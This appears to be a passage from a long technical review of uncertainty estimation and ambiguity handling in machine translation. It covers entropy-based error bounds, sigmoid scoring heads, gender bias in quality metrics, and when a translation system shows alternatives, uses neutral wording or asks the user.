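Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, proved why low confidence is often a good warning. They studied language models that answer questions, and counted differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer. They defined a model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its probabilities from the correct ones. If only one answer is right, the error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer.

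High entropy then guarantees some error. If there are two options and the entropy is at least 0.56 nats, neither option, including the right one, has a probability above 0.75. The error is therefore at least −ln 0.75, or about 0.29 nats.

Low entropy guarantees less, because a model can be confidently wrong. But each such mistake adds a large loss, so a model with a low average loss can't make many of them. If the entropy is 0.325 nats or less, one option has a probability of at least 0.9, and if that option is wrong, the loss is at least −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. A model with an average loss of 0.1 nats can therefore make these mistakes in at most 4.3% of all cases (0.1/2.30). If 80% of its predictions are this confident, at least 94.6% of those confident predictions are right.

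The guarantee covers only the average, so it does not identify which confident answers are wrong. *Position*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that most uncertainty measures show whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. These measures would rate a model as certain even if it gave the same wrong answer every time.

The proofs also require a single right answer. The next table shows what happens without one, assuming that the correct probabilities for the "they" sentence are 0.6 for the masculine and 0.4 for the feminine.

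| Pronoun in the source | Model's probabilities, masculine and feminine | Entropy (nats) | Error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she" | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| "she" | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| "they" | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| "they" | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.18 |

The model with the higher entropy has the larger error with "she" but no error with "they", where the confident model is far from the correct probabilities. A developer who used entropy as a quality score would prefer the confident model in both cases.

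### Scoring each token separately

Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, tried to fix the score. They mostly use "ambiguity" to mean paraphrase variation. In their example, the German "Ich werde anfangen" can become "I will begin" or "I will start". A standard model uses a function called softmax, which makes its probabilities add up to one. If "begin" and "start" are equally common, neither can have a probability above 0.5, although both are right.

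The effect can be large. Human raters gave "Disgusting, persistent odor" a perfect score as a translation of "Ekelhafter, dauerhafter Geruch". The translation model Tower gave it a probability-based score of only 0.07, because it split probability among "persistent", "permanent" and "lasting", and between "odor" and "smell".

Dinh and Niehues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each token's raw score z into a number between 0 and 1:

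σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each token's score does not depend on the others, so "begin" and "start" can both score 0.99. But changing the function isn't enough. Ordinary training data has one translation for each source, and training usually treats every other token as wrong. If half of the translators wrote "begin", it is counted as right in half of the examples and wrong in the rest. By the earlier derivation for the mechanic, the score with the lowest average loss is still 0.5. The training also has to change which tokens count as wrong, which it does in five steps.

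1. The developer takes a trained model, leaves it unchanged, and adds a copy of its output layer that uses sigmoid instead of softmax.
2. At each position in a human translation from the training data, the translator's token serves as the correct example.
3. A program sorts the original model's probabilities from high to low and looks for a sharp drop, of more than 30% and more than 0.005. The tokens above the drop are "dominant", meaning that they are probably valid alternatives.
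4. The program draws ten other tokens as incorrect examples, choosing common tokens more often and leaving out the dominant ones.
5. Training raises the new layer's score for the correct token and lowers its scores for the incorrect ones.

The loss at each position is

L = −ln s(y*) − ∑ ln(1 − s(v))

where s is the new layer's score, y* is the translator's token, and the sum runs over the ten incorrect examples v. If the model splits its probability between "begin" and "start", both are dominant. Each is sometimes the correct example and never an incorrect one, so both scores can approach 1. The original model still writes the translation. The new layer, called the Sigmoid Head, only scores its tokens, and the product of these scores is the quality estimate.

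BoostedProb, an earlier method by the same researchers, needs no training. It scores each dominant token by the total probability of all dominant tokens, so "begin" and "start" would each score close to 1.

The table shows how closely each score correlated with translation quality when Tower supplied the probabilities. WMT24 is a set of test texts from an annual translation competition. COMET Kiwi, which Cheng and Vlachos also used, is a program trained on human ratings.

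| Translations | Softmax | BoostedProb | Sigmoid Head | COMET Kiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower's own, WMT24 English–German | 0.148 | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.562 |
| Tower's own, WMT24 English–Spanish | 0.183 | 0.446 | 0.415 | 0.525 |
| Other systems', WMT24 English–German | 0.094 | 0.215 | 0.272 | 0.349 |
| Other systems', biomedical, average of seven languages | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.325 | 0.197 |

For Tower's own translations, the Sigmoid Head beat softmax in all nine target languages and BoostedProb in seven. COMET Kiwi led, but its lead may be exaggerated because the quality scores came from XCOMET, a program from the same family. Human raters scored the other systems' translations, and there COMET Kiwi still led on the WMT24 texts, which resemble its training data, but fell behind on biomedical texts.

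Entropy predicted quality no better than probability did. The researchers sampled ten translations of each source and used the entropy over whole sentences as the score. On the WMT24 texts, this score had a correlation of 0.093 with quality, compared with 0.468 for the Sigmoid Head.

Leaving dominant tokens out of the incorrect examples accounts for much of the improvement. In a test with DeltaLM, another translation model, it raised the correlation from 0.142 to 0.394. When those tokens are included, the sigmoid layer can learn to treat valid alternatives as mistakes, which is almost the same problem softmax has.

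### What the repair would do for the mechanic

Dinh and Niehues did not test gender, but the rules of their method, BoostedProb, suggest how it would score an ambiguous case. If "El" has a probability of 0.55 and "La" 0.45, the drop is 18%, so both are dominant. If the split is 60/40, the drop is 33%. Assuming the search stops at the first sharp drop, only "El" is then dominant, and BoostedProb gives it 0.6 and "La" 0.4, the same as softmax. With two options, BoostedProb raises the less likely one's score above its softmax probability only if that probability is at least about 0.41.

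The Sigmoid Head is more forgiving, because a token that is not dominant is only occasionally one of the ten incorrect examples. Suppose translators choose a token in a share r of cases, and in the other cases the program draws it n times on average. The score that minimises the loss is then

s = r / (r + (1 − r)n)

For a rare word that makes up 0.1% of the training text, n is about 0.01. If translators choose it 30% of the time, its best score is 0.98. For an article such as "La", which might make up 3% of the text, n is about 0.3 and the best score is only 0.59, while the dominant "El" can still approach 1. The method therefore works worst for very common words, which in Spanish include the articles that show a person's gender.

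### SCONES, an earlier use of separate scores

In *Jam or Cream First?*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2022) had already used sigmoid outputs to generate translations. They pointed out that a 50/50 probability split between two translations can mean either that both are valid or that the model is uncertain which one is. Their method, SCONES, trains the whole model to predict for each token whether it can continue a valid translation.

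SCONES treats every token except the translator's as incorrect, but weights these incorrect examples by α, which is usually below 1. If translators choose a token in a share r of cases, its best score is r / (r + α(1 − r)).

| Weight α | Score if 30% of translators choose it | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

A lower weight raises all the scores and brings them closer together. The scores still contain the information about how common each option is, since anyone who knows α can calculate r from the score. The Sigmoid Head loses this information for dominant tokens because their scores all approach 1.

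SCONES was designed to improve translation, not to estimate its quality. It raised BLEU scores by about 1% to 9% in all six translation directions tested. On BLEURT, which uses a neural network to compare a translation with the reference, it did slightly worse than softmax for English–German.

When many good paraphrases share the probability, a very short or even empty translation can be more probable than any of them. SCONES also reduced this problem. In German–English, searching for the single most probable translation lowered the softmax model's BLEU score from 39.6 to 23.7, but with SCONES and an α of 0.2, the score fell only from 39.3 to 39.1.

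### Valid options and likely readings

A score of 0.99 for both "El" and "La" would mean both are acceptable. It would not show whether the mechanic is equally likely to be a man or a woman, or whether 95% of mechanics in such messages are men. A system needs those probabilities if it gives both forms only when the less likely one is at least 20% likely, or if it must revise its guess when more text arrives.

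The original softmax layer still provides the probability shares, so the two layers could work together. An even softmax split with two high sigmoid scores would suggest that both options are good, while an even split with two low scores would suggest that the model cannot identify a good translation. However, the Sigmoid Head uses the original model's probabilities to identify valid alternatives. If a model wrongly splits its probability for the "she" sentence, "El" becomes dominant there too, and training never marks it as incorrect. No one has tested whether combining the layers can distinguish an acceptable masculine form from one that is a common mistake.

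### Ambiguity or ignorance

Most attempts to separate ambiguity from ignorance come from question answering, so their conclusions may not carry over to translation. This applies to all the attempts described from here to the discussion of quality metrics.

Tomov and colleagues proved that no calculation from a model's probabilities alone can distinguish uncertainty due to an ambiguous source from uncertainty due to the model's error. If the model's probabilities over K answers match the correct ones, the error is zero. But if the only correct answer is the one with the lowest probability, that probability is at most 1/K, so the error is at least ln K. Any score computed from the same probabilities is identical in both cases. For example, the 60/40 split over the mechanic's gender is right when the source says "they" and wrong when it says "she".

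Comparing several models does not solve the problem. The usual measure of their disagreement is the entropy of their average probabilities minus the average of their entropies. Suppose one model always writes "el mecánico" and another always writes "la mecánica". Their disagreement is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options. Developers would normally read this as a sign of ignorance, even though the models' average is 50/50, which may be exactly the target.

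Tomov and colleagues tested existing methods for identifying a model's errors. They used questions whose correct answer probabilities they could estimate from how often facts appear together in text. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna, giving probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. On questions like this, methods that compare a model's answers, combine several models or examine a model's internal states all did little better than chance.

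The test has two limits here. First, its correct probabilities are corpus frequencies, which are only one possible target. Second, the experiment covers only questions where several answers are right, although the proof also applies when some of the possible answers are wrong. "Elsa" and "Anna" are both right whatever the person asking had in mind, as with "begin" and "start". But if the mechanic is a woman, "el mecánico" is wrong, even though nothing in the source shows her gender.

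### When an ambiguous question lowers uncertainty

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separated these situations with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer, another has several, and the third leaves out information needed to answer it. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers. A language model drafted the questions and people checked them.

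The study tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five language models. The table shows how well some of these measures picked out wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The last column combines clear questions with ambiguous ones.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
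| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

On average, every measure did worse when there was more than one source of uncertainty, but for opposite reasons. When a question had several right answers, the models spread their probability over them. If N answers are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/N and a surprisal of ln N, so a correct answer looks doubtful. When a question was ambiguous, the models usually chose one interpretation and answered it consistently. They almost never asked for clarification, and their measured uncertainty was lower than for clear questions they got wrong.

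The older translation models in the WinoMT tests similarly had lower gender entropy for "they" than for "he" and "she". A developer who took low uncertainty as a sign of quality would have trusted the translations of the "they" sentences most, even though nothing in the source supported their choice of gender.

The drop in the last column is harder to apply to translation. The study counts any direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, since the model should have asked for clarification, but a translation that uses "el mecánico" for "they" could still be correct. The main tests also left out models that reason before answering, though a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same drop.

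### Adding information about ambiguity

If uncertainty means different things for clear and ambiguous questions, a program that predicts errors can take this into account. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained one predictor for each kind of question and combined them:

predicted error = (1 − a) × E_clear + a × E_ambiguous

Here E_clear and E_ambiguous are the two predictors' outputs, and a is the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous. When a dataset already labels ambiguity, a can be 0 or 1 instead. The table uses the same scale as before and shows results for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, which contains many ambiguous questions, and TriviaQA, which contains fewer.

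| Questions and measure | Uncertainty only | With estimated ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, six measures combined | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, six measures combined | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The extra information considerably improved error predictions based on semantic entropy alone, but added little when the predictor already had six measures. One of the researchers' examples is "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which has two accepted answers, 256 and 21. The predicted chance of an error was 73.8% using semantic entropy alone, but almost zero using a related method that adjusts the prediction for ambiguity.

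Oddly, estimated ambiguity often worked better than the labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Another possibility is that the estimate also reflects how difficult a question is. Results for the weakest of the six measures support the second explanation. On TriviaQA, that measure's score rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with estimated ambiguity but was 0.196 with the labels. A language model produced the TriviaQA labels, so labeling errors may also explain some of the difference.

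For translation, the labels would have to depend on the target language. "The mechanic called" forces a choice of gender in Spanish but not in Finnish, which has no grammatical gender.

### Looking at interpretations instead of answers

Some methods add the missing information to a question and see how the answers change. For the mechanic, a developer could translate the source once with "The mechanic is a man" added and once with "The mechanic is a woman" added. Averaging the probabilities from both translations and taking the entropy gives the total uncertainty. The average of the two translations' own entropies is the uncertainty that remains once the gender is known. Subtracting this from the total gives the part due to ambiguity.

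The calculation works only if the model uses the added sentence. The next table shows results for three invented models that all use the masculine form when told that the mechanic is a man.

| Masculine share when told "a woman" | Total uncertainty | Remaining uncertainty | Part due to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The source is equally ambiguous in all three cases, but the method detects no ambiguity if the model always uses the masculine. OPUS-MT came close to this in Russian, where it never used a feminine noun for the mechanic, even with "she".

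Nahum and colleagues call this suppression and prove that it occurs whenever a model gives the same answers under every interpretation. The opposite error, inflation, occurs when a model changes its answer because of rewording that does not affect the meaning. They also prove that if each interpretation leads to a single, distinct answer, the answers add no information about ambiguity.

One method therefore measures ambiguity without using the answers. A language model lists possible clarifications of the question, groups those with the same meaning and, in one version, estimates how likely each interpretation is. The entropy of these interpretations is the ambiguity score. Averaged over three datasets and several models, the method ranked an ambiguous input above a clear one about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best method that used answers and 50% for chance. It also generated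 4 to 26 times less text. The improvement in accuracy is small, and the method would still misjudge many individual sentences.

For translation, leaving out the answers has a drawback. Someone who is asked for the possible meanings of "The mechanic called" would probably not list a male and a female mechanic, because the English sentence does not seem ambiguous. The prompt would have to mention that the target language marks gender. A list of interpretations would also include both meanings of "The man saw the woman with the telescope", even though one Spanish translation covers both. Comparing translations, unlike comparing interpretations, shows whether the target language forces a choice.

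Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, look for ambiguity inside the model before it answers. A language model rewrote clear medical questions to make them vague, for instance by removing clinical details. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations that the two versions produced in the model:

u = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations after the model reads the question, w and b are learned values, and u is the estimated ambiguity. The probe needs no repeated sampling. Asking for clarification when u was high improved the models' accuracy by an average of 9.48%.

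However, the probe may have partly learned to recognise the style of the rewritten questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise this concern about earlier work that compared ambiguous questions with clarified versions. A translation probe trained on WinoMT could use an even easier shortcut, detecting the word "they". A fair test would need ambiguous sentences without that pronoun, such as "The mechanic called".

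### Do quality metrics prefer one gender?

If a model gives one gender a higher probability, a score computed from its probabilities will also favor that gender. Separate quality metrics can be biased too, even though they did not produce the translation. *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis et al., 2025) tested ten metrics as part of WMT 2025 and found that none treated the two genders equally.

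The dataset starts with the GAMBIT texts, which mention a person's occupation but not their gender, and adds Turkish and Finnish versions of the English originals. A language model then produced a masculine and a feminine translation of each text in eleven languages, changing only the words that depend on gender. After filtering, 8,771 texts remained for each of the 33 language pairs. A second language model checked a tenth of the data. It found no differences besides gender between the two translations in 98% of the Portuguese cases and 87% of the Icelandic ones, and many of the problems it reported were false alarms.

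Since the source gives no gender, both translations should get the same score, but the difference was statistically significant for every metric in every language. For the 2022 version of COMET Kiwi, the two scores differed by 0.010 on average, while its scores on these texts ranged from about 0.62 to 0.87.

The study also expresses each difference as a percentage of the metric's range, from 3.1% for one metric to 104.3% for UvA-MT. An average difference can't be larger than the range, so the researchers probably calculated the range from scores they had already averaged. The percentages are useful for comparing occupations within a metric, but they probably exaggerate how much of the scale the differences cover.

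Those comparisons show a general preference for the masculine. In the ten occupations with the strongest masculine preference, which include ships' engineers and plumbers, the average advantage was between 15.4% and 18.0%. In the ten with the strongest feminine preference, which include midwives and childcare workers, the average advantage was between 0.8% and 7.2%, and COMET Kiwi preferred the masculine in four of them.

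Filandrianos and colleagues also report larger differences when the source is English than when it is Turkish or Finnish, and suggest that English carries stronger gender associations. A simpler explanation is that UvA-MT, the metric with the largest difference, scored only translations from English. The other nine metrics have an average difference of about 13%, and including UvA-MT raises the average to 22%. That increase is close to the gap they report for several target languages, such as Czech, where the difference is 22.6% from English and 13.4% from Finnish.

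A small preference in a metric can become a large one in a translation system. Some systems generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. If the masculine and feminine versions are otherwise identical, even a difference of 0.01 decides the gender every time. Developers can also use a metric's scores as rewards in training. Suppose a model uses the masculine 70% of the time and the feminine 30%, and the metric scores the masculine 0.01 higher. By the formula for reward training, the masculine share rises to 72% when the penalty β for moving away from the original model is 0.1, and to 86% when β is 0.01.

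## What the system should show the user

When a message doesn't specify the mechanic's gender, a translation system can choose one form, offer both, use wording that doesn't reveal the gender, or ask the user. The best choice depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and whether the user could notice and correct it. The predictive distribution helps estimate only the likelihood of an error.

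### Committing to one reading

Most systems show a single translation. This gives the user nothing extra to read, and it is sensible when one reading is nearly certain, as with the financial sense of "bank" in "I'm going to the bank". If the system guesses wrong, someone has to correct the translation or accept the error.

In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured how much effort it takes to correct gender in translations. They had 88 professional translators and Italian high-school students edit Google Translate's output. For each sentence, one person edited the translation to refer to a woman and another edited it to refer to a man. The table gives totals for 250 sentences whose English source left the gender open.

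| Target language and editors | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, professionals | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, professionals | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| German, professionals | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |

Google Translate had usually written the masculine, so nearly every sentence needed a change to become feminine. The feminine version took Italian professionals 178% longer than the masculine when the English was ambiguous, but only 36% longer when it specified the gender.

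Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what a customer would pay a translator for this work. Under a scheme that charges more for heavier editing, the feminine version of the same Italian texts would cost €202.63 and the masculine €177.30. A small drop in the feminine editing score could shrink that gap, because the price per word jumps when the score reaches 10, and the feminine average was 10.92.

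The editors in this study could read both languages and knew which gender was right, but many users of translation systems can't check the output. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that people who didn't know both languages relied too much on translations, mainly because they had no way to evaluate them, not because they were confident in them. A woman who uses machine translation to write to a Spanish landlord may never learn that her letter describes her as a man.

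### Offering alternatives

Google Translate began showing feminine and masculine translations side by side in 2018. According to Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, the first version covered single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and Turkish phrases and sentences translated into English.

Google's current help page says users can see both feminine and masculine translations for single words in "several languages", and for short phrases and sentences in fewer, but it doesn't name the languages. The two versions appear in alphabetical order of their labels, so an English-speaking user sees "feminine" first. This avoids presenting the masculine as the default, but the order doesn't indicate which form is more likely. In some cases the user sees only one gender, with a message that gender-specific translations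 are limited.

A sentence about several people of unknown gender needs more than two versions. Each person doubles the number of possible translations, because every existing version can take a masculine or a feminine form for that person. With n independent two-way ambiguities there are 2ⁿ versions, which is 4 for two people, 8 for three and 1,024 for ten. A "you" that could be formal or informal would double the number again.

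Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, avoid writing out every version. For "The secretary was angry with the boss", their system produces one Spanish translation with the choices built in:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

Three separate choices would allow eight combinations, but only four are grammatical because "enojado" ("angry") has to agree in gender with the secretary. The system links the first two choices to the secretary and the third to the boss, so the user makes one decision for each person instead of comparing four sentences.

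Ordinary training data contain no such choices, so Garg and colleagues built a pipeline that adds them to existing translations.

1. A language model marks each person in the English sentence as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. It learned to do this from labelled sentences in which only grammatical evidence, such as a pronoun, counted, and stereotypes did not.
2. A translation model rewrites the human translation twice, making every ambiguous person masculine in one version and feminine in the other. It can change only the gender of words, so the two versions otherwise match.
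3. A program merges the versions and inserts a choice wherever they differ.
4. Another language model links each choice to a person in the source.

They then trained a translation model on the result so that it writes the choices and links itself. The table shows the model's precision, which is the share of the alternatives it offered that were right, and its recall, which is the share of the needed alternatives that it offered.

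| Target language | Sentences given alternatives: precision, recall | Choices matching the human ones: precision, recall | Choices linked to the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.7%, 87.5% | 48.2%, 55.6% | 94.2% |
| Spanish | 94.3%, 92.0% | 62.4%, 66.4% | 92.5% |
| French | 87.3%, 86.7% | 59.0%, 67.3% | 92.5% |
| Portuguese | 92.2%, 94.4% | 59.5%, 63.5% | 94.2% |
| Russian | 80.7%, 77.2% | 37.6%, 39.8% | 91.0% |
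| Italian | 93.7%, 89.4% | 53.0%, 50.9% | 94.6% |

The model was good at recognising which sentences needed alternatives, even in Italian, for which it had no human-checked examples of choices. The scores in the middle column are much lower, partly because valid synonyms count as mismatches. When the pipeline started from the human translation, so that the wording already matched, its choices in Spanish had a precision of 88.1% and a recall of 93.0%, so much of the gap may be paraphrase variation. General translation quality hardly suffered, with BLEU falling by 0 to 0.7 points.

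This method does not need a model that spreads its probability over the genders. It learns from labels that mark people whose gender the grammar doesn't indicate, so it could offer both forms even if an ordinary version of the model would give "el mecánico" a probability of 0.99. Because one output contains both forms, the model can be nearly certain of what to write. But someone has to supply labels for each kind of ambiguity. Garg and colleagues covered only masculine and feminine forms, so a system for formality or word sense would need new data.

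Alternatives also fail if the user can't tell them apart. Someone who doesn't read Spanish needs a label in their own language, such as "if the mechanic is a woman". Translating the output back into English, a common check, would not help here because both versions come back as "The mechanic called". It may even do harm, since the survey *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) describes an experiment in which back-translation made users more confident without improving the text they produced. The survey also reports evidence that people who know only one language can revise translations if they get options or background knowledge.

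Showing the model's probability beside each version is less promising. According to *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025), ordinary users find numerical indicators of translation quality hard to interpret. They could easily mistake "60%" for a score for the translation instead of the chance that the mechanic is a man.

Chatbots can offer alternatives in a note below the translation. In *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT*, Oprea (2025) tested 175 sentences in five target languages and found that ChatGPT gave alternatives more often than Google Translate. But ChatGPT's main translation tended towards the masculine about as much as Google Translate's, so a user who copies only that translation does not benefit from the note.

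### Wording that keeps the ambiguity

A translation can sometimes preserve the source's ambiguity. The message from the garage could become "Llamaron del taller para avisar de que la reparación estaba terminada" ("They phoned from the garage to say that the repair was finished"), which is ordinary Spanish and fits a mechanic of any gender. A model can assign it full confidence because it is correct whichever reading is true. But it omits that the caller was a mechanic, which would matter in a dispute about who had said what.

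The neutral translations in mGeNTE, one of the test sets used with the matched sentences, show how professionals handle this. One source sentence, quoted in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), begins "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". A German translator replaced the masculine "Die Rentner" with "Die Menschen in Rente" ("people in retirement"), adding two words. The Spanish version, "Hay pensionistas que están a favor" ("There are pensioners who are in favour"), removes the masculine article but weakens the claim, since a few pensioners would be enough to make it true.

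Translators also rarely agree on the neutral wording. When three of them rewrote the same sentences, their versions were identical in only 9.3% of cases in German, 11% in Spanish, 13.5% in Italian and 14.9% in Greek. A model that had learned from all of them would have high entropy over wordings but no entropy over gender, because all the versions are neutral.

Language models are better at identifying when neutral wording is needed than at producing it. Savoldi and colleagues had five openly available models label each source sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it to match. The labels were mostly right in all four target languages, but most of the models often wrote a gendered translation after labelling a sentence neutral. Detailed guidelines in the prompt helped, especially with larger models. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

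An analysis of the best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, suggests why its labels were of so little use. The label "neutral" had about the same influence on gendered translations as on neutral ones. The model also relied mostly on the task description when it chose a label, but on the guidelines and examples of neutral translations when it translated.

Grammar makes neutral wording harder in some languages than in others. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* gives a Polish translation of "The most outstanding students were awarded" that names both genders, which requires writing the adjective, noun and verb twice. In *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) use French forms that combine the endings, as in "Ce.tte diététicien.ne est reconnu.e" ("This dietitian is known"), which changes three of the four words. The four language models they tested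 almost never produced the neutral pronoun "iel", even when the prompt was designed to encourage inclusive French.

Ambiguity is also hard to keep in English when the source language doesn't mark a distinction that English does, such as gender in pronouns. In an example from *Translate With Care* (2025), an Azerbaijani text introduces Pauline and Atif and then uses a genderless pronoun for one of them. The reference translation reads "One is compassionate and kind", which keeps the ambiguity but sounds odd.

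Readers' expectations matter as much as grammar. *GFG* (2024) describes institutional writing as the setting where people most readily accept neutral language, and the sentences in the mGeNTE test set come from the European Parliament. "People in retirement" suits a parliamentary speech better than a text message, so success on mGeNTE may not carry over to everyday translation.

Keeping the translation neutral works best when the source only leaves out a detail. For example, "When were you born?" can become "¿Fecha de nacimiento?" ("Date of birth?"), which avoids choosing between the formal and informal "you". But no natural Spanish sentence covers both meanings of "I saw her duck", so a system has to handle sentences like that another way.

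### Asking the user

Clarify, a feature of the translation service DeepL, is the most prominent product that prompts users for their intended meaning. It highlights ambiguous passages and offers translations to choose from. DeepL announced it in March 2025, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025).

DeepL's *Context matters! Introducing Clarify, your on-demand translation expert* gives two examples. German has masculine, feminine and gender-neutral words for "lawyer", so Clarify lets the user choose. The date 03/04/2025 is probably 4 March if an American wrote it, but most Germans would read it as 3 April, so Clarify asks which date the user means. Getting the date wrong could make someone miss a meeting.

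DeepL launched Clarify for paying subscribers, and only for translation between English and German. DeepL's product page, *Clarify*, still described only that language pair in May 2026. According to the page, the feature asks users about gender, idioms, numbers, dates and specialised terms, among other subjects. DeepL's descriptions give no figures for how many ambiguities the feature finds or how many of its questions are unnecessary.

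Those figures matter because users may assume that nothing is ambiguous unless the system asks about it. A DeepL engineer says in a company article that he can be confident no ambiguities remain because he can see the questions Clarify has asked. That inference is safe only if Clarify misses very few ambiguities. A user who has answered two questions about a letter may check it less carefully than one who got no help, and so overlook a third ambiguity.

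Google took a different approach in February 2026. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* (Sheets, 2026) describes alternative translations in Google Translate, with an "understand" button that explains them and an "ask" button for further questions. Because the user has to ask, this helps people who already suspect a problem. The announcement is about idioms and tone and does not mention gender.

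Users may also not want to answer questions. *The Logovista English–Japanese Machine Translation System* (Wright, 2026) describes a commercial system sold from 1992 to at least 2012. Its developers put considerable effort into tools that let users mark the structure of a sentence or choose between translations of a word. Wright, the system's main programmer, reports that users rarely used these tools and overwhelmingly preferred automatic translation, even when it was imperfect, but gives no usage figures. Marking sentence structure is also much harder than answering "Is the mechanic a man or a woman?", so users' reluctance may have had more to do with those tools than with questions in general.

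Asking the user doesn't help if they don't know the answer, as *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* points out, so the system needs an "I don't know" option that makes it use neutral wording or show both forms.

### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule is to ask when the chance of an error, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of asking:

p × C > c

Here p is the chance that the translation would be wrong, C is the harm the error would do, and c is the burden of asking the user, measured on the same scale. With C = 10 and c = 1, the system should ask when p is above c/C, or 10%. A 40% chance of error has an expected harm of 4, which is more than the burden of asking, so the system should ask. A 2% chance has an expected harm of 0.2, so it should translate without asking.

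The same calculation applies to showing alternatives. If the effort of reading a second version is scored at 0.3, showing both is worthwhile once the chance of error passes 3%. With these values, showing alternatives is always better than asking a question, provided the user can pick the right one. Asking makes more sense in a spoken conversation, where listing several versions is tedious.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a language model to make such decisions when answering ambiguous questions. The model could answer directly, give several answers or ask for clarification. Its reward was

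accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

and the developers stated α and β in the prompt. If a question would raise expected accuracy by δ, asking pays when δ is greater than α. Giving several answers pays when δ is greater than β times the number of extra words. Models that had only been told the costs did not adjust to them properly, while the trained model did, even for costs it had not met in training. Another language model played the user, so the experiment does not show how much a question annoys a real person.

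The simple rule assumes the user always knows the answer. If the user knows it only a fraction k of the time, the expected benefit of asking falls to k × p × C. With a 40% chance of error, C = 10 and k = 0.2, the benefit is 0.8, less than the 1 needed to justify asking.

The rule also changes when the user can correct the translation afterwards. If the user would notice a wrong gender at once and could fix it with one click, the penalty for an error might fall from 10 to 2. A 40% chance of error then carries an average penalty of only 0.8, so the system should translate first and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, REVOIR, that accounts for such corrections. It lists possible intentions, simulates the user's reply to a question and estimates how much the reply would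 improve the result. It then compares asking with acting at once and, where possible, receiving a correction.

In tests on household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct answers, REVOIR often found no advantage in asking. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, whether or not a question would have helped. None of this involved translation, and the argument against asking when corrections are easy does not apply to users who can't read the translation.

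All these rules depend on an accurate estimate of p. The next table keeps the costs at 10 and 1 and shows what happens when the model's estimate is wrong.

| Model's estimate of the chance of error | True chance | Expected cost by the model's estimate | Decision | Actual average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 4 | Ask | 1 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.2 | Translate | 0.2 |
| 2% | 40% | 0.2 | Translate | 4 |
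| 40% | 2% | 4 | Ask | 1 |

False confidence adds an average loss of 3 per message compared with the right decision, while false doubt adds only 0.8. Of the 1,000 messages about mechanics, 400 are about women. A model that assigns 98% probability to the masculine never prompts the user to choose, and its errors produce a total loss of 4,000. Prompting the user every time would have produced a loss of 1,000.

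The older models in the WinoMT tests come close to this case, since their average gender entropy on ambiguous sentences was no higher than that of a 96/4 split. If a model split every sentence this way, the expected loss from an error would be 0.4, too low to trigger a question to the user. Lowering the threshold to 4% would trigger questions, including needless ones about sentences where the estimate is right.

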